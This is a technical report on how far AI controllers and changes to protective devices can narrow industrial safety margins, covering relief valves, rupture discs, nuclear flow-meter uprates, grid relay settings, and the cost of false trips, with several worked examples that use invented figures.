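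The engineers had also given the AI 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's readings. Sometimes these conflicted and left the AI no permitted action. At other times they ruled out actions that the conventional controller took and the AI would otherwise have chosen. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax the constraints responsible. The building's control system kept its own safety checks throughout and could take over if the AI violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.

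Other plants could use the same comparison. If the AI controller logs the actions its constraints rejected, engineers can see which constraint most often ruled out a more profitable move. A hardwired device will not appear in that log unless the software has a matching limit, so engineers need to add the device's setting to the comparison before drawing a conclusion.

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had less success. In their research factory, an AI controller ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a boiler and heat storage. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compared it with conventional rules over 90 simulated days and three real ones:

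| | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (kelvin) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

Costs under AI control were 18% lower in simulation but almost 4% higher in the real network. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because the test lasted only three days and the storage tanks started at different temperatures in the two real runs. Carbon dioxide emissions were slightly lower with the AI. The work was publicly funded and the researchers had no product to sell, so it is a useful check on the vendors' results. It gives assessors reason to be wary of any forecast that rests on simulation alone.

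The network had a software fallback that restored the conventional rules if the temperature in a storage tank left its permitted range, which was 45–85°C during production. The researchers attribute the AI's failure to exploit changing electricity prices mainly to missing forecasts and to the way they had set up its rewards. They don't blame the fallback for the poor result. They gave the AI only three settings for each piece of equipment and made the heat and power units run for at least three hours at a time. As at Google, engineers had programmed these restrictions, which helped to keep operation stable but limited what the AI could gain.

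There is also little independent evidence that learned control beats good conventional control. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, most of them at universities, tested the two methods on a heat pump in a house. Compared with a constant temperature setting, the learned controller saved 20.9% of the energy (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3%) and model predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9%), so the trial can't show which was better. The researchers estimated that the learned controller would take about a third less engineering work to install in another house, which could be a good reason to choose it but is unrelated to running closer to a limit.

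*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* also cites a 2025 study that reported energy savings of 14–21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. This result makes large cooling savings more plausible, but it doesn't show which limit kept the controller from saving more.

### Why no protective device appears as the cap

The deployments differ widely in what their owners measured and who reported it. Several of the companies did not name a nearest limit, so the nearest limits in the table are partly inferred from the task.

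| Deployment | Duration | Baseline | Nearest limit | Who reported the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fadhili gas plant | Not stated | Not stated | Probably acid gas left in the product | Owner and vendor |
| Evonik Oxeno | Not stated | Not stated | Product quality | Owner |
| ENEOS Materials | 35 days, then about a year of testing | Manual control | Liquid level and product quality | Owner and vendor |
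| Google, direct control | Nine months | Past performance | Software bounds | Owner |
| Two commercial cooling sites | Three months each | Tuned conventional controller | Software constraints, and equipment capacity at high load | Developers and vendor |
| Darmstadt heating network | Three days | Conventional rules | Supply temperature and restricted settings | University researchers |

None of these reports, including those from 2026, identifies a relief valve, pressure switch or relay as the limit on the gain. At Fadhili, ENEOS and the two cooling sites, the existing safety functions stayed in service and the AI still saved energy. A company that wants to save steam or electricity therefore has little reason to start by questioning its hardwired protection.

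The reports are much weaker evidence about plants that earn more by pushing pressure, temperature or speed toward a trip. Most projects aimed to cut consumption, where a high-pressure device is unlikely to interfere. Companies also chose where to use AI. ENEOS looked for a process that still needed frequent manual adjustment and offered a meaningful gain in stability, quality or energy use, and it might never have considered a unit running close to its trip setting. Owners and vendors also have little reason to publicise a gain they failed to get. For a plant that already runs at full output near a trip, its own records are better evidence than any of these deployments.

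## Measuring the margin that each fixed device takes

When a plant's records show that a protective setting limits output, engineers can usually find the reason for the setting in the device's manual. Relief valves and rupture discs need a gap between the normal pressure and the pressure at which they act, and manufacturers publish how large it should be. Some designs need a smaller gap than others, so a company can sometimes increase output by changing the device and still have protection that no software can alter.

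### Why a spring-loaded valve needs room

A company can't gain operating room by tightening the relief valve's spring to raise its set pressure if the valve is already set at the legal limit. Under the pressure-vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the set pressure of a single relief valve may not exceed the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, according to Emerson's *Pressure relief valve engineering handbook* (2012). The code allows the pressure to rise up to 10% above that maximum while the valve is venting (21% in a fire). The invented plant's valve already opens at the vessel's rating of 20.0 bar, and the 2.0 bar above that is only for emergencies, so any extra room has to come from below the set pressure.

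The margin the valve needs depends on the forces on its disc. In the earlier example, a spring presses on a disc of 10 square centimetres with 2,000 newtons. At 18 bar the gas pushes back with 1,800 newtons, so only 200 newtons hold the disc shut. At 19 bar only 100 newtons remain. The seal is therefore weakest just before the valve opens, when the plant most needs it to be tight. Close to the set pressure, gas starts to escape audibly or visibly between the disc and its seat, which engineers call simmer. In Emerson's diagrams of typical valves, simmer begins at 98% of the set pressure.

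A valve can start to leak well before that point, though less noticeably. The usual test, from the American Petroleum Institute, holds the valve at 90% of its set pressure and counts bubbles from the outlet. At moderate pressures, a small valve with a metal seat may pass 40 bubbles a minute, or about 17 litres of gas a day. That is very little, but the test doesn't measure leakage at 95%. Emerson also warns that metal seats need careful maintenance to stay tight, especially after the valve has opened. Valves with soft seats, made of rubber or plastic, must not leak at all in the test, and some designs stay tight up to 95%, but soft seats tolerate a narrower range of temperatures and chemicals.

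The valve may also open slightly above or below its set pressure. The ASME code allows an error of 3% either way for set pressures above about 4.8 bar, so the invented plant's valve could open anywhere from 19.4 to 20.6 bar.

Once open, the valve doesn't close at its set pressure, because the gas now pushes on a larger area of the disc. Engineers call the drop in pressure needed to close it blowdown. A typical adjustable spring-loaded valve for gas has a blowdown of 7–10%, so one that opens at 20.0 bar closes between 18.0 and 18.6 bar. Some non-adjustable valves need a drop of 20% or more. If the process normally runs above the closing pressure, the valve may keep venting after the upset has passed.

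The customary ceiling for a metal-seated valve is 90% of the set pressure. This convention is based on a leak test, and a plant does not become dangerous by running at 91%. The contents list in SAFTENG's *2010 Section VIII — Division 1 Nonmandatory Appendix M* shows that ASME's guidance on these pressure differences is in a nonmandatory appendix.

Older rules of thumb leave a wider margin. *Ludwig's Applied Process Design for Chemical and Petrochemical Plants*, a design textbook extracted on GlobalSpec, suggests setting the valve 15–20% above normal operating pressure in systems below about 69 bar, and 7–15% above it at higher pressures. For a valve set at 20.0 bar, the first range gives a normal pressure of 16.7 to 17.4 bar. The invented plant's original average of 17.0 bar is in the middle of that range, and the 17.4 bar that the AI controller allows is at the top. An engineer who applied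 the rule without checking what it covers would keep 17.4 bar as the limit, whatever valve the plant had.

### What a pilot-operated valve changes

In a pilot-operated valve, process pressure holds the main valve shut. A small tube carries gas from the vessel to the space above a piston, which sits on the main seat. In many designs the piston's upper area is about 30% larger than the seat, so the same pressure pushes down harder than it pushes up, and the seal gets tighter as the pressure rises. With a seat of 10 square centimetres and a piston of 13, the net closing force is 540 newtons at 18 bar and 570 at 19.

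The pilot is a small spring-loaded valve. At the set pressure it opens and vents the gas above the piston, and the vessel's pressure then lifts the piston. The whole device runs on the pressure of the process fluid, without electricity or software, so it is as much hardwired protection as a spring-loaded valve is. The ASME code also requires the design to be fail-safe. For example, if the piston's seal is damaged and can't hold pressure, the main valve opens.

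Emerson says plants can operate at up to 95% of the set pressure with most pilot-operated valves and up to 98% with some. The 98% figure deserves some caution because it allows a plant with a 20.0 bar valve to run at 19.6 bar, and a valve at the low end of its tolerance would already have opened at 19.4 bar. Emerson also sells spring-loaded valves, so it has no obvious reason to disparage them, though it earns more from a customer who replaces one.

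Pilot-operated valves can also close sooner, and most of the designs that open gradually need a pressure drop of only 3–4% to do so. Emerson lists their drawbacks as a high initial cost, complexity, limits on the temperatures and chemicals they can handle, and trouble with polymers or viscous fluids. A plant whose material solidifies in narrow tubes, like the one AIChE described, would be a poor candidate for them.

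### The invented plant with a different valve

The invented plant's pressure switch trips at 18.0 bar because that is 90% of the relief valve's set pressure. A pilot-operated valve with a 95% ceiling would let the company raise the trip point to 19.0 bar. If the AI controller keeps the standard deviation of the pressure at 0.12 bar, the average pressure can rise from 17.4 to 18.4 bar, which is worth $2.0 million a year before the cost of buying and fitting the valve.

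If some other limit, such as the compressor's power, caps the average pressure at 17.9 bar, the new valve is worth only $1.0 million a year.

In that second case the plant may not need the AI. With the new valve and the old controller, five standard deviations below the switch is 18.0 bar, so the average could reach the 17.9 limit. Raising the average from 17.0 to 17.9 bar is worth $1.8 million a year, the same as the valve and the AI would earn together. A company that assessed the projects separately might expect $0.8 million from the AI and $1.8 million from the valve, but it would collect only $1.8 million in total.

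A soft seat in a spring-loaded valve might also allow 95%, probably for less money. But that valve would close between 18.0 and 18.6 bar, so once opened, it might stay open with the process at its new average of 18.4 bar. A pilot-operated valve with a 3–4% blowdown would close at 19.2 to 19.4 bar. If the average can't go above 17.9 bar anyway, the soft seat looks much better.

Raising the switch setting also narrows the pressure gap that kept the relief valve from opening. Pressure often keeps rising briefly after a switch acts, because pumps take time to stop and valves to close. If it rises another 0.8 bar, a trip that used to peak at 18.8 bar would peak at 19.8, and a relief valve that opens 3% early would vent. Engineers need to measure this overshoot in past trips, or simulate it, before they raise the setting. The invented figures also leave out the switch's own error.

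### Rupture discs

The operating ratio, which is the highest normal pressure divided by the burst pressure, shows how much margin a rupture disc takes. A disc has no seat to leak, but repeated loading near its burst pressure fatigues the metal. McMaster-Carr's *Pressure-Relief Discs*, a supplier's catalogue, warns that exceeding the specified ratio shortens the disc's life, and gives 80% for its graphite discs. A disc that fails early stops the plant until someone replaces it.

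The margin depends heavily on the disc's design. In a tension-type disc, pressure pushes into the hollow side of a dome and stretches it until it tears. In a reverse-acting disc, pressure pushes on the bulging side, and the dome holds until it snaps through. Continental Disc Corporation's *CDC Product Selection Guide* (2020) has a separate branch for applications at 80% or below. The company's *Fundamentals of Rupture Disc Devices* (2019) gives 90–95% for scored reverse-acting discs, which have a groove cut into the metal to guide the tear, and notes that they cost more and can be very fragile.

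Makers sometimes quote a ratio of 100% for discs that still need a margin below their marked burst pressure. Fike's *Premium Pressure Relief* lists one product at 95% under ASME rules and 100% under European ones, mostly because the two define the ratio differently. The ASME figure is a share of the marked burst pressure, and the European figure is a share of the lowest pressure at which the disc might burst. Chemical Engineering's *Modern rupture discs support increased plant capacity* gives the standard ASME burst tolerance as 5% either way for pressures above 40 psi (2.8 bar). The lowest burst pressure is then 95% of the marked one, so both figures describe the same maximum operating pressure.

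Buyers can also lose margin when they order a disc. A maker doesn't always hit the requested pressure exactly, so the two parties agree on a manufacturing range within which the marked pressure may fall. In an example from BS&B, another maker, a customer who orders discs for 100 psi with a 10% range may receive a batch marked anywhere from 90 to 100 psi, and the burst tolerance then applies on top. For a 20.0 bar vessel, the same 10% range could produce a disc marked 18.0 bar. At a ratio of 95%, its operating ceiling would be 17.1 bar, which is below the invented plant's present 17.4 bar. With a range of zero, which BS&B also offers, the ceiling would be 19.0 bar.

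| Device on a 20.0 bar vessel | Customary ceiling | Highest normal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Spring-loaded valve, metal seat | 90% | 18.0 bar |
| Spring-loaded valve, soft seat | 90%, some 95% | 18.0–19.0 bar |
| Pilot-operated valve | 95%, some 98% | 19.0–19.6 bar |
| Graphite rupture disc | 80% | 16.0 bar |
| Scored reverse-acting disc | 90–95% | 18.0–19.0 bar |

The disc figures assume a marked burst pressure of 20.0 bar. Every ceiling in the table applies to the highest normal pressure, including swings, so the average pressure must be lower.

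A disc and a valve can also work together. Emerson describes putting a disc below a metal-seated valve, so that nothing leaks in normal operation and the valve can still close after an upset, though the burst disc then needs replacing. The ASME code reduces the valve's rated capacity by 10% unless that pair of devices has been tested together. Operators also have to monitor the space between the two, or a leaking or burst disc could go unnoticed.

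### Nuclear plants that gained power from a better meter

In American nuclear plants, part of the margin covered errors in measuring the reactor's power, and owners found a way to recover that part. The case shows how much output a plant can lose to a known measurement error, but not how much it loses to a relief valve or a switch, because the limit here is a licensed power level.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require owners to analyze their emergency cooling as if the reactor were running 2% above its licensed power. The extra 2% allowed for instruments that read too low. For example, if the cooling could handle 3,060 megawatts of heat, the reactor could be licensed for only 3,000, even if the plant's instruments were much more accurate than the rule assumed.

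Operators calculate a reactor's heat output mainly from the flow of feedwater (the water that the plant turns into steam) and the heat that each kilogram absorbs. A 1% error in the measured flow therefore causes an error of about 1% in the calculated power. Plants traditionally measured this flow with a venturi, a narrowed section of pipe in which the pressure drops as the water speeds up. Deposits can build up in the narrow part and increase the pressure drop, so the meter reads too high and operators run the reactor below its permitted power. For this reason, Nuclear Engineering International described feedwater flow as the least reliable of the measurements over time.

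Ultrasonic meters avoid the narrowing. One common type sends pulses of sound diagonally across the pipe, both with and against the flow. The pulses that travel with the flow arrive slightly sooner, and the time difference gives the water's speed. The manufacturer Sensia says on its page *Nuclear feedwater measurement* that its meter with eight such paths measures flow to within 0.3%, compared with a typical 2%. The *Nuclear Feedwater Flow Measurement Application Guide* (1999), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, covers three types of ultrasonic meter as well as the older kind.

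Owners began asking for credit for better meters before the rule changed. Texas Utilities requested an exemption for the two reactors at Comanche Peak because of an upgraded feedwater meter (NRC 1999). In June 2000 the commission amended the rule so that any owner could assume an uncertainty of less than 2%, with sufficient justification. NRC calls the resulting power increases "measurement uncertainty recapture" uprates and puts them at less than 2% of licensed power. Caldon (2000), which made the meters and had commented on the proposed rule, expected increases of 1% to 1.7%, depending on the accuracy an owner could demonstrate. The upper figure is the original 2% minus an uncertainty of 0.3%.

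For a reactor that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity, 1.7% is 17 megawatts. If we assume the reactor runs 90% of the time and its power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, the extra output is worth about $5.4 million a year. Hotte and Zobin wrote in *Feasibility of Measurement Uncertainty Recapture for CANDU Reactors* that a majority of US nuclear plants had adopted the approach.

The Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska gave up its approved power increase before using any of it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission approved a rise from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts of heat in January 2004. Westinghouse then told the owner that the ultrasonic meter, made by AMAG, might not be accurate enough. In May the owner asked to return to 1,500, and the commission agreed within a week. If the plant had gone ahead with a meter that read too low, its reactor could have run above the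 power that the safety analysis covered while every display looked normal.

Nuclear Engineering International had earlier reported that plants using Crossflow, an ultrasonic meter, recovered 5 to 15 megawatts of electricity. Crossflow was AMAG's meter, so part of that recovery may also have been measurement error.

EPRI proposed another route, a software method that takes many redundant measurements around the plant and calculates the set of values that best fits all of them and the laws of conservation of mass and energy. A wrong flow reading then stands out because it is inconsistent with temperatures and pressures elsewhere. NRC staff issued a draft safety evaluation of the method in 2023. The method requires neither an AI controller nor a change to the reactor's shutdown systems.

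### Power lines and the relays that protect them

Regulators of the US power grid told owners to set their protection so that it doesn't interfere with normal operation. A protective relay monitors a line and opens circuit breakers when it detects a short circuit. One common kind, the distance relay, divides voltage by current to get impedance, which drops sharply in a short circuit because the voltage falls and the current jumps. Impedance also drops when load is heavy and voltage is low, so a relay with too high an impedance threshold can open the breakers when there is no short circuit.

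On 14 August 2003, relays in Ohio and Michigan disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no short circuit on them. The load moved to neighbouring lines, more relays acted, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. In *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), the US federal energy regulator, FERC, approved a mandatory standard that requires owners to set such relays to detect faults reliably without restricting the load that lines can carry.

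Under the standard's main option, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a loading period of about four hours. Owners have to check this with the voltage at 85% of normal and the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees, which is roughly the condition of a stressed grid. For a 345-kilovolt line rated at 1,000 amperes, the relay must not operate at or below 1,500 amperes. At 1,500 amperes and 85% voltage, the impedance is about 113 ohms, compared with about 199 ohms at rated load and full voltage. Another option uses 115% of the line's 15-minute rating, which is usually higher than the four-hour rating.

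So the relay doesn't reduce an ordinary line's capacity. But a relay set to allow heavier loads also detects fewer distant faults, and owners may need extra equipment to cover those it misses. On some lines, particularly long ones, a relay can't meet the 150% figure and still protect the line properly. The standard then allows a less demanding setting, but the owner has to use the resulting lower capability as the line's rating, so the relay restricts what the grid can carry.

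Many older relays are electromechanical and many newer ones run software. The standard applies to both, but an owner can change a setting much more easily in a software relay, so it is less of a fixed limit.

Weather-based ratings make this calculation harder. A line's rating mostly reflects how hot the wire may get before it sags too close to the ground or loses strength. Cold air and wind cool the wire, so a rating based on conservative seasonal weather leaves capacity unused most of the time. In 2021 FERC ordered transmission providers to use ratings adjusted for air temperature in near-term operations. Some grid companies also adjust for wind and sunshine.

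Suppose the line above is rated at 1,300 amperes on a cold, windy day. A relay set not to trip at 1,500 amperes then has a margin of only about 15% above the rating, instead of 50%. If the weather allowed 1,550 amperes, the relay, which did not limit the line under seasonal ratings, could disconnect it at a load the wire can carry safely. The owner then has to either raise the relay's setting, after checking that it still detects faults, or cap the weather-based rating. Keeping the full 50% margin would require a cap of 1,000 amperes, and the owner would gain nothing from better weather data.

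### Which margin a better controller can recover

In these cases the gap between normal operation and a limit covers several different things, and each shrinks for a different reason. Splitting up the 3.0 bar between the invented plant's original average and its vessel rating shows how much a new valve and an AI controller each recover:

| What the margin covers (all figures invented) | Original plant | AI controller only | New valve only | Both |
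|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the relief valve's opening pressure | 0.60 bar | 0.60 bar | 0.60 bar | 0.60 bar |
| Room the valve needs to stay tight | 1.40 bar | 1.40 bar | 0.40 bar | 0.40 bar |
| Ordinary swings, three standard deviations | 0.60 bar | 0.36 bar | 0.60 bar | 0.36 bar |
| Upsets that nobody has measured | 0.40 bar | 0.24 bar | 0.40 bar | 0.24 bar |
| Average pressure | 17.0 bar | 17.4 bar | 18.0 bar | 18.4 bar |

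No controller can reduce the pressure margin a valve needs to stay tight. A metal seat leaks at the same pressure whether an AI or a person runs the plant, so this part of the margin shrinks only when the company changes the device.

Better measurement reduces the margin needed for measurement error. A better controller reduces it only if it also estimates the true value more accurately, as EPRI's method is meant to do. The AI in the chilled-water plant recovered this kind of margin when it learned to compensate for a sensor that read 2°F too high. Neither approach affects the error in a relief valve's spring, because the valve doesn't use the plant's sensors.

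The 0.24 bar that the AI controller recovers from ordinary swings is a real gain if the standard deviation does fall to 0.12.

The remaining margin covers what engineers don't know, and they can often reduce it by learning more. The textbook's 15–20% is partly this kind of margin, and so is a seasonal line rating. Vessels can have it too. Emerson notes that a vessel's maximum allowable working pressure, calculated from the actual thickness of its metal, is normally higher than the design pressure the buyer specified. If nobody has done that calculation, engineers use the design pressure instead. If a company has the vessel assessed, it may find that the relief valve can legally open at a higher pressure, and it could then raise every other setting too.

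The AI controller in the table seems to recover 0.16 bar of the margin for unmeasured upsets, which accounts for $0.32 million of its $0.8 million annual gain. That recovery comes only from the formula, which reduces the margin for upsets along with the margin for ordinary swings, although the upsets may be as large as before. Unless the plant's records or a simulation show that the AI also limits such upsets, the company should keep the full 0.40 bar. The average pressure would then be 17.24 bar with the old valve, and the AI's gain would be $0.48 million a year.

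## Counting trips and pricing them

The pressure switch can stop the invented plant for two unrelated reasons. A part of the switch or its wiring can fail, which causes a false trip at any operating pressure. The switch can also work properly and stop the plant because the pressure has reached 18.0 bar, which happens more often the closer the plant runs to that limit. Only the false trips are a cost of owning the switch, because the others result from the operating point and the company can avoid them by lowering the average pressure. Each trip costs $1 million either way, so an assessor who has only the total number of trips can't tell how much of the cost to attribute to the switch.

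### False trips and voting

Circuits that shut the plant down when they lose power are prone to false trips, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, distinguish the false operation of one component from a false trip of the protective function. Designers can reduce false trips by having several sensors measure the same pressure and vote on whether to trip the plant. Either sensor can trip the plant in one-of-two voting, but two-of-three voting requires at least two sensors to agree, which keeps one sensor's fault from tripping the plant.

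The process industry's main safety standard requires designers to specify a maximum false-trip rate but gives no formula for calculating it, according to Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. Ye derives these approximations:

- One sensor: λ
- One-of-two: 2λ
- Two-of-three: 6(1 − β)²λ²R + βλ

Here λ is the rate at which a single sensor fails in a way that sends a trip signal, R is the average time to repair it, and β is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. Engineers call these common-cause failures. An example is a frozen pipe that feeds all three sensors.

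The R term in the two-of-three formula covers separate failures that overlap. Any of the three sensors can fail first, at a combined rate of 3λ. One of the other two must then fail before the first is repaired, which has a probability of about 2λR. The product is 6λ²R, and the factor (1 − β)² excludes common-cause failures, which the βλ term covers.

Suppose each sensor in the invented plant causes 0.1 false trips a year, and 5% of failures have a common cause. Each sensor also develops 0.02 hidden faults a year that would stop it from tripping the plant, and technicians test it annually. Such a fault lasts half a year on average before a test finds it, so one sensor has a probability of failure on demand of 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%.

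| Arrangement (all figures invented) | False trips per year | Cost per year | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | $100,000 | 1% |
| One-of-two | 0.2 | $200,000 | 0.06% |
| Two-of-three | 0.005 | $5,000 | 0.09% |

A second sensor makes the protection much more dependable but doubles the false trips. Adding a third sensor and requiring two to agree removes almost all of the false trips with little loss of safety.

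The $5,000 covers only common-cause failures. Overlapping failures add about $450 a year if technicians repair a failed sensor within three days, and about $4,500 if repairs take a month. A plain pressure switch may give no sign that it has failed, because the other two keep the plant running. If nobody notices the failure until the annual test, the extra cost is about $27,000 a year. Engineers can avoid most of that cost with a lamp or alarm that shows when one switch disagrees with the others.

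Formulas differ a little between sources. Lundteigen and Rausand compare three sets of formulas in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. One set doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting, which would raise the $5,000 to $10,000. Repair speed can matter more than the choice of formula.

### Which hardwired devices can vote

Voting between pressure switches doesn't require software. In a circuit that trips the plant when it loses power, wiring two switch contacts in series gives one-out-of-two voting, because either contact can break the circuit. The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes the same wiring for the outputs of two controllers.

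An electrician can set up two-of-three voting by using switches with two contacts each and wiring three parallel branches, one for each pair of switches. If one switch opens, the branch that connects the other two still carries current. If two open, no branch carries current and the plant trips. This wiring works for float switches, temperature switches and protective relays, since they all open or close a contact.

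The piping arrangement determines how many shutdown valves must close to stop the flow. In Ye's example of two valves in series on a pipeline, closing either one stops the flow. This is good for safety, but either valve can also close when it shouldn't. Voting among the sensors does not prevent false trips that start in the valves.

A relief valve can't use voting logic, because the same metal parts sense the pressure and release it. Two full-size relief valves or rupture discs side by side act like a one-of-two vote, since either can open without the other. A rupture disc below a relief valve is closer to a two-of-two vote, because gas escapes only if both open, but this also means both must work in an emergency. The remedies for a relief valve that opens too early are a better valve, better maintenance or a wider margin.

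Voting also helps less when the devices share a weakness. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) found that common-cause hardware failures were the main concern in the redundant analogue protection of a nuclear plant. Three identical switches on one pipe can fail together, so engineers may prefer separate connections and different makes.

### Measured rates

The invented rate of 0.1 false trips a year is high for a real switch. SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010), a handbook from a Norwegian research organisation, implies 1.1 trip-causing failures per million hours for a pressure switch, or about 0.01 a year. The figure is about 0.004 a year for a pressure transmitter, which sends a continuous reading instead of opening a contact.

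A later edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), draws on maintenance records from 54 facilities, most of them Norwegian and offshore. It reports about 0.018 failures a year in the safe direction per shutdown valve. Some of these failures only keep a closed valve from opening, so the rate of false closures may be lower. But the figure excludes failures of the small pilot valve that triggers the main one.

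At these rates, false trips from one switch and one shutdown valve would cost the invented plant about $27,000 a year, roughly two thirds of it from the valve. Two-of-three voting among switches would save only about $9,000 a year, compared with $95,000 at the invented rate. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software tool for designers, treats extra hardware as justified if it returns at least 15% on the capital. By that test, the plant could justify spending about $630,000 on voting at the invented rate and about $60,000 at the measured rate.

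Ottermo and colleagues put the common-cause share for shutdown valves at 8%, close to the invented 5%. Their common-cause figures come from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which analysed about 12,000 maintenance records. But the share may differ for false trips because, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out, a stuck actuator can stop a valve from closing but can't make it close too early.

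Component failure rates also leave out some causes. A flame detector can react to reflected sunlight as if it were fire, or respond correctly to a welder's torch. People make mistakes too, and the best public record of these comes from the power grid. Grid overseers count a misoperation whenever protection acts without need, acts too slowly or fails to act. The *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) from ReliabilityFirst, a regional overseer in the United States, reports a fall from 277 misoperations in 2016 to 133 in 2024. Over the last five of those years, component faults accounted for 44% and human error for 39%. The human errors included wrong settings, faulty wiring and test switches left open.

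According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation. WECC, which oversees the western grid, reported a misoperation rate of 4.3% in its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*. Six of the misoperations were failures or delays in clearing a fault, which WECC considers more severe than unnecessary trips.

The 4.3% can't go into Ye's formulas because it is a share of all protection operations, not a rate per device per year. It also mixes older relays with ones that run software. But the human errors are a reason not to rely on voting alone, since three relays with the same wrong setting will vote the same way.

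### What a shutdown costs

Public figures for the cost of a trip are scarce. WIKA, which sells temperature sensors, says that shutting down a hydrocracker (a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter fuels) can cost up to a million dollars a day. If staff catch a false trip before a full shutdown, WIKA says, labour and compliance can cost up to five figures. These are estimates without measurements behind them, and WIKA uses them to promote sensors that cause fewer false trips. They are at least plausible. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down.

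A company can price a trip better from its own accounts. It can multiply the hours lost by what the plant earns in an hour, then add the cost of spoiled product, restart fuel and any repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand also list stress on equipment during shutdown and startup, which may show up only in later maintenance bills.

Lost production counts in full only if the plant can't make it up later, for example by using spare capacity the following week. Plants that already run as close to their trip settings as operators dare usually can't make it up, so trips tend to cost the most at the plants that would gain the most from a smaller margin.

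### The risk of restarting

Every shutdown leads to a restart, which is more dangerous than steady running. The US Chemical Safety Board cites an industry finding that process safety incidents occur five times more often during startup than during normal operation. The source is a 1992 collection of large property losses, and it isn't clear whether the comparison is per hour or in total. If it is per hour, a two-day restart adds the risk of about eight days of normal running. If it compares totals and a plant spends 1% of its time starting up, startup is about 500 times as dangerous per hour, and a two-day restart carries as much risk as almost three years of normal running.

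The CSB also cites a 2010 study that found half of process safety incidents in refining happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. That suggests the risk per hour during these events is well above five times normal, but neither figure is good enough to price a restart.

Of the 38 significant incidents that CSB (2005) had investigated since 1998, three happened during the startup of continuous equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170. CSB noted that operators run many automatic systems by hand during startup. An AI controller trained on normal operation would probably be switched off then too.

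In 2001, mechanical trouble during a startup at a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, sent an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic into a tank. The plastic foamed into the connecting pipes and hardened, blocking the way to the vent line, and gas pressure built up behind it. When workers tried to open the tank about 12 hours after the attempted startup, the cover blew off and killed three of them.

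Two people died at Bayer CropScience in West Virginia in 2008, when a vessel exploded during a restart after a long outage in which the company had upgraded the control system. CSB found that staff had not tested and calibrated the equipment before restarting, and that operators had too little training on the new controls. A plant that installs an AI controller during an outage could make the same mistakes. CSB doesn't attribute either startup to a false trip, so the two cases are evidence about restarts in general.

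Rushing makes an unplanned restart worse. AIChE's *Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024) warns that pressure to resume production can cut troubleshooting short, so staff repeat whatever fixed the problem last time. ReliabilityFirst describes the same habit on the grid, where owners re-energise equipment before finding the fault, and the protection then misoperates again.

Frequent false trips also weaken the protection. Ye notes that operators lose trust in a device that keeps stopping the plant, and may bypass it. If staff at the invented plant bypassed the switch for one week a year, the switch's probability of failure on demand would rise from 1% to almost 3%.

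### Trips from running too close

In 1944 the engineer S. O. Rice derived a formula for how often a randomly varying quantity crosses a given level. For smooth swings that follow a bell curve, it is:

trips per year = base rate × exp(−k² / 2)

As before, k is the number of standard deviations between the average and the limit. The base rate is the number of times a year the pressure rises through its average. Rawat, Morone and colleagues (2026) show in *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings* that this rate depends on how quickly a quantity changes relative to the size of its swings. A controller that makes the swings smaller but faster therefore loses a little of the benefit of smaller swings.

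Suppose the invented plant's pressure rises through its average once an hour, or 8,760 times a year. At k = 5, ordinary swings trip the plant 0.033 times a year, about once in 30 years. At k = 4, they trip it 2.9 times a year, 90 times as often.

With the AI controller's standard deviation of 0.12 bar, lowering k from 5 to 4 raises the average pressure from 17.40 to 17.52 bar. The plant earns another $0.24 million a year but pays about $2.9 million for trips.

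| k (all figures invented) | Average pressure | Trips per year | Earnings compared with k = 5 | Cost of trips | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 17.34 bar | 0.002 | −$0.12 million | $0.00 million | −$0.12 million |
| 5.0 | 17.40 bar | 0.033 | 0 | $0.03 million | −$0.03 million |
| 4.9 | 17.41 bar | 0.054 | +$0.02 million | $0.05 million | −$0.03 million |
| 4.5 | 17.46 bar | 0.35 | +$0.12 million | $0.35 million | −$0.23 million |
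| 4.0 | 17.52 bar | 2.9 | +$0.24 million | $2.9 million | −$2.7 million |

To find the most profitable k, engineers look for the point where a slightly smaller margin earns exactly as much as it costs in extra trips. Reducing k by a small amount earns the value of a bar times the standard deviation, for each unit of k. The extra trips cost the price of a trip times the slope of the crossing formula. Setting the two equal gives:

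value per bar × standard deviation = cost per trip × base rate × k × exp(−k² / 2)

In millions of dollars, this is 0.24 = 8,760 × k × exp(−k² / 2). Solving by trial and error gives a k of about 4.9. The plant would then trip from ordinary swings about once every 20 years.

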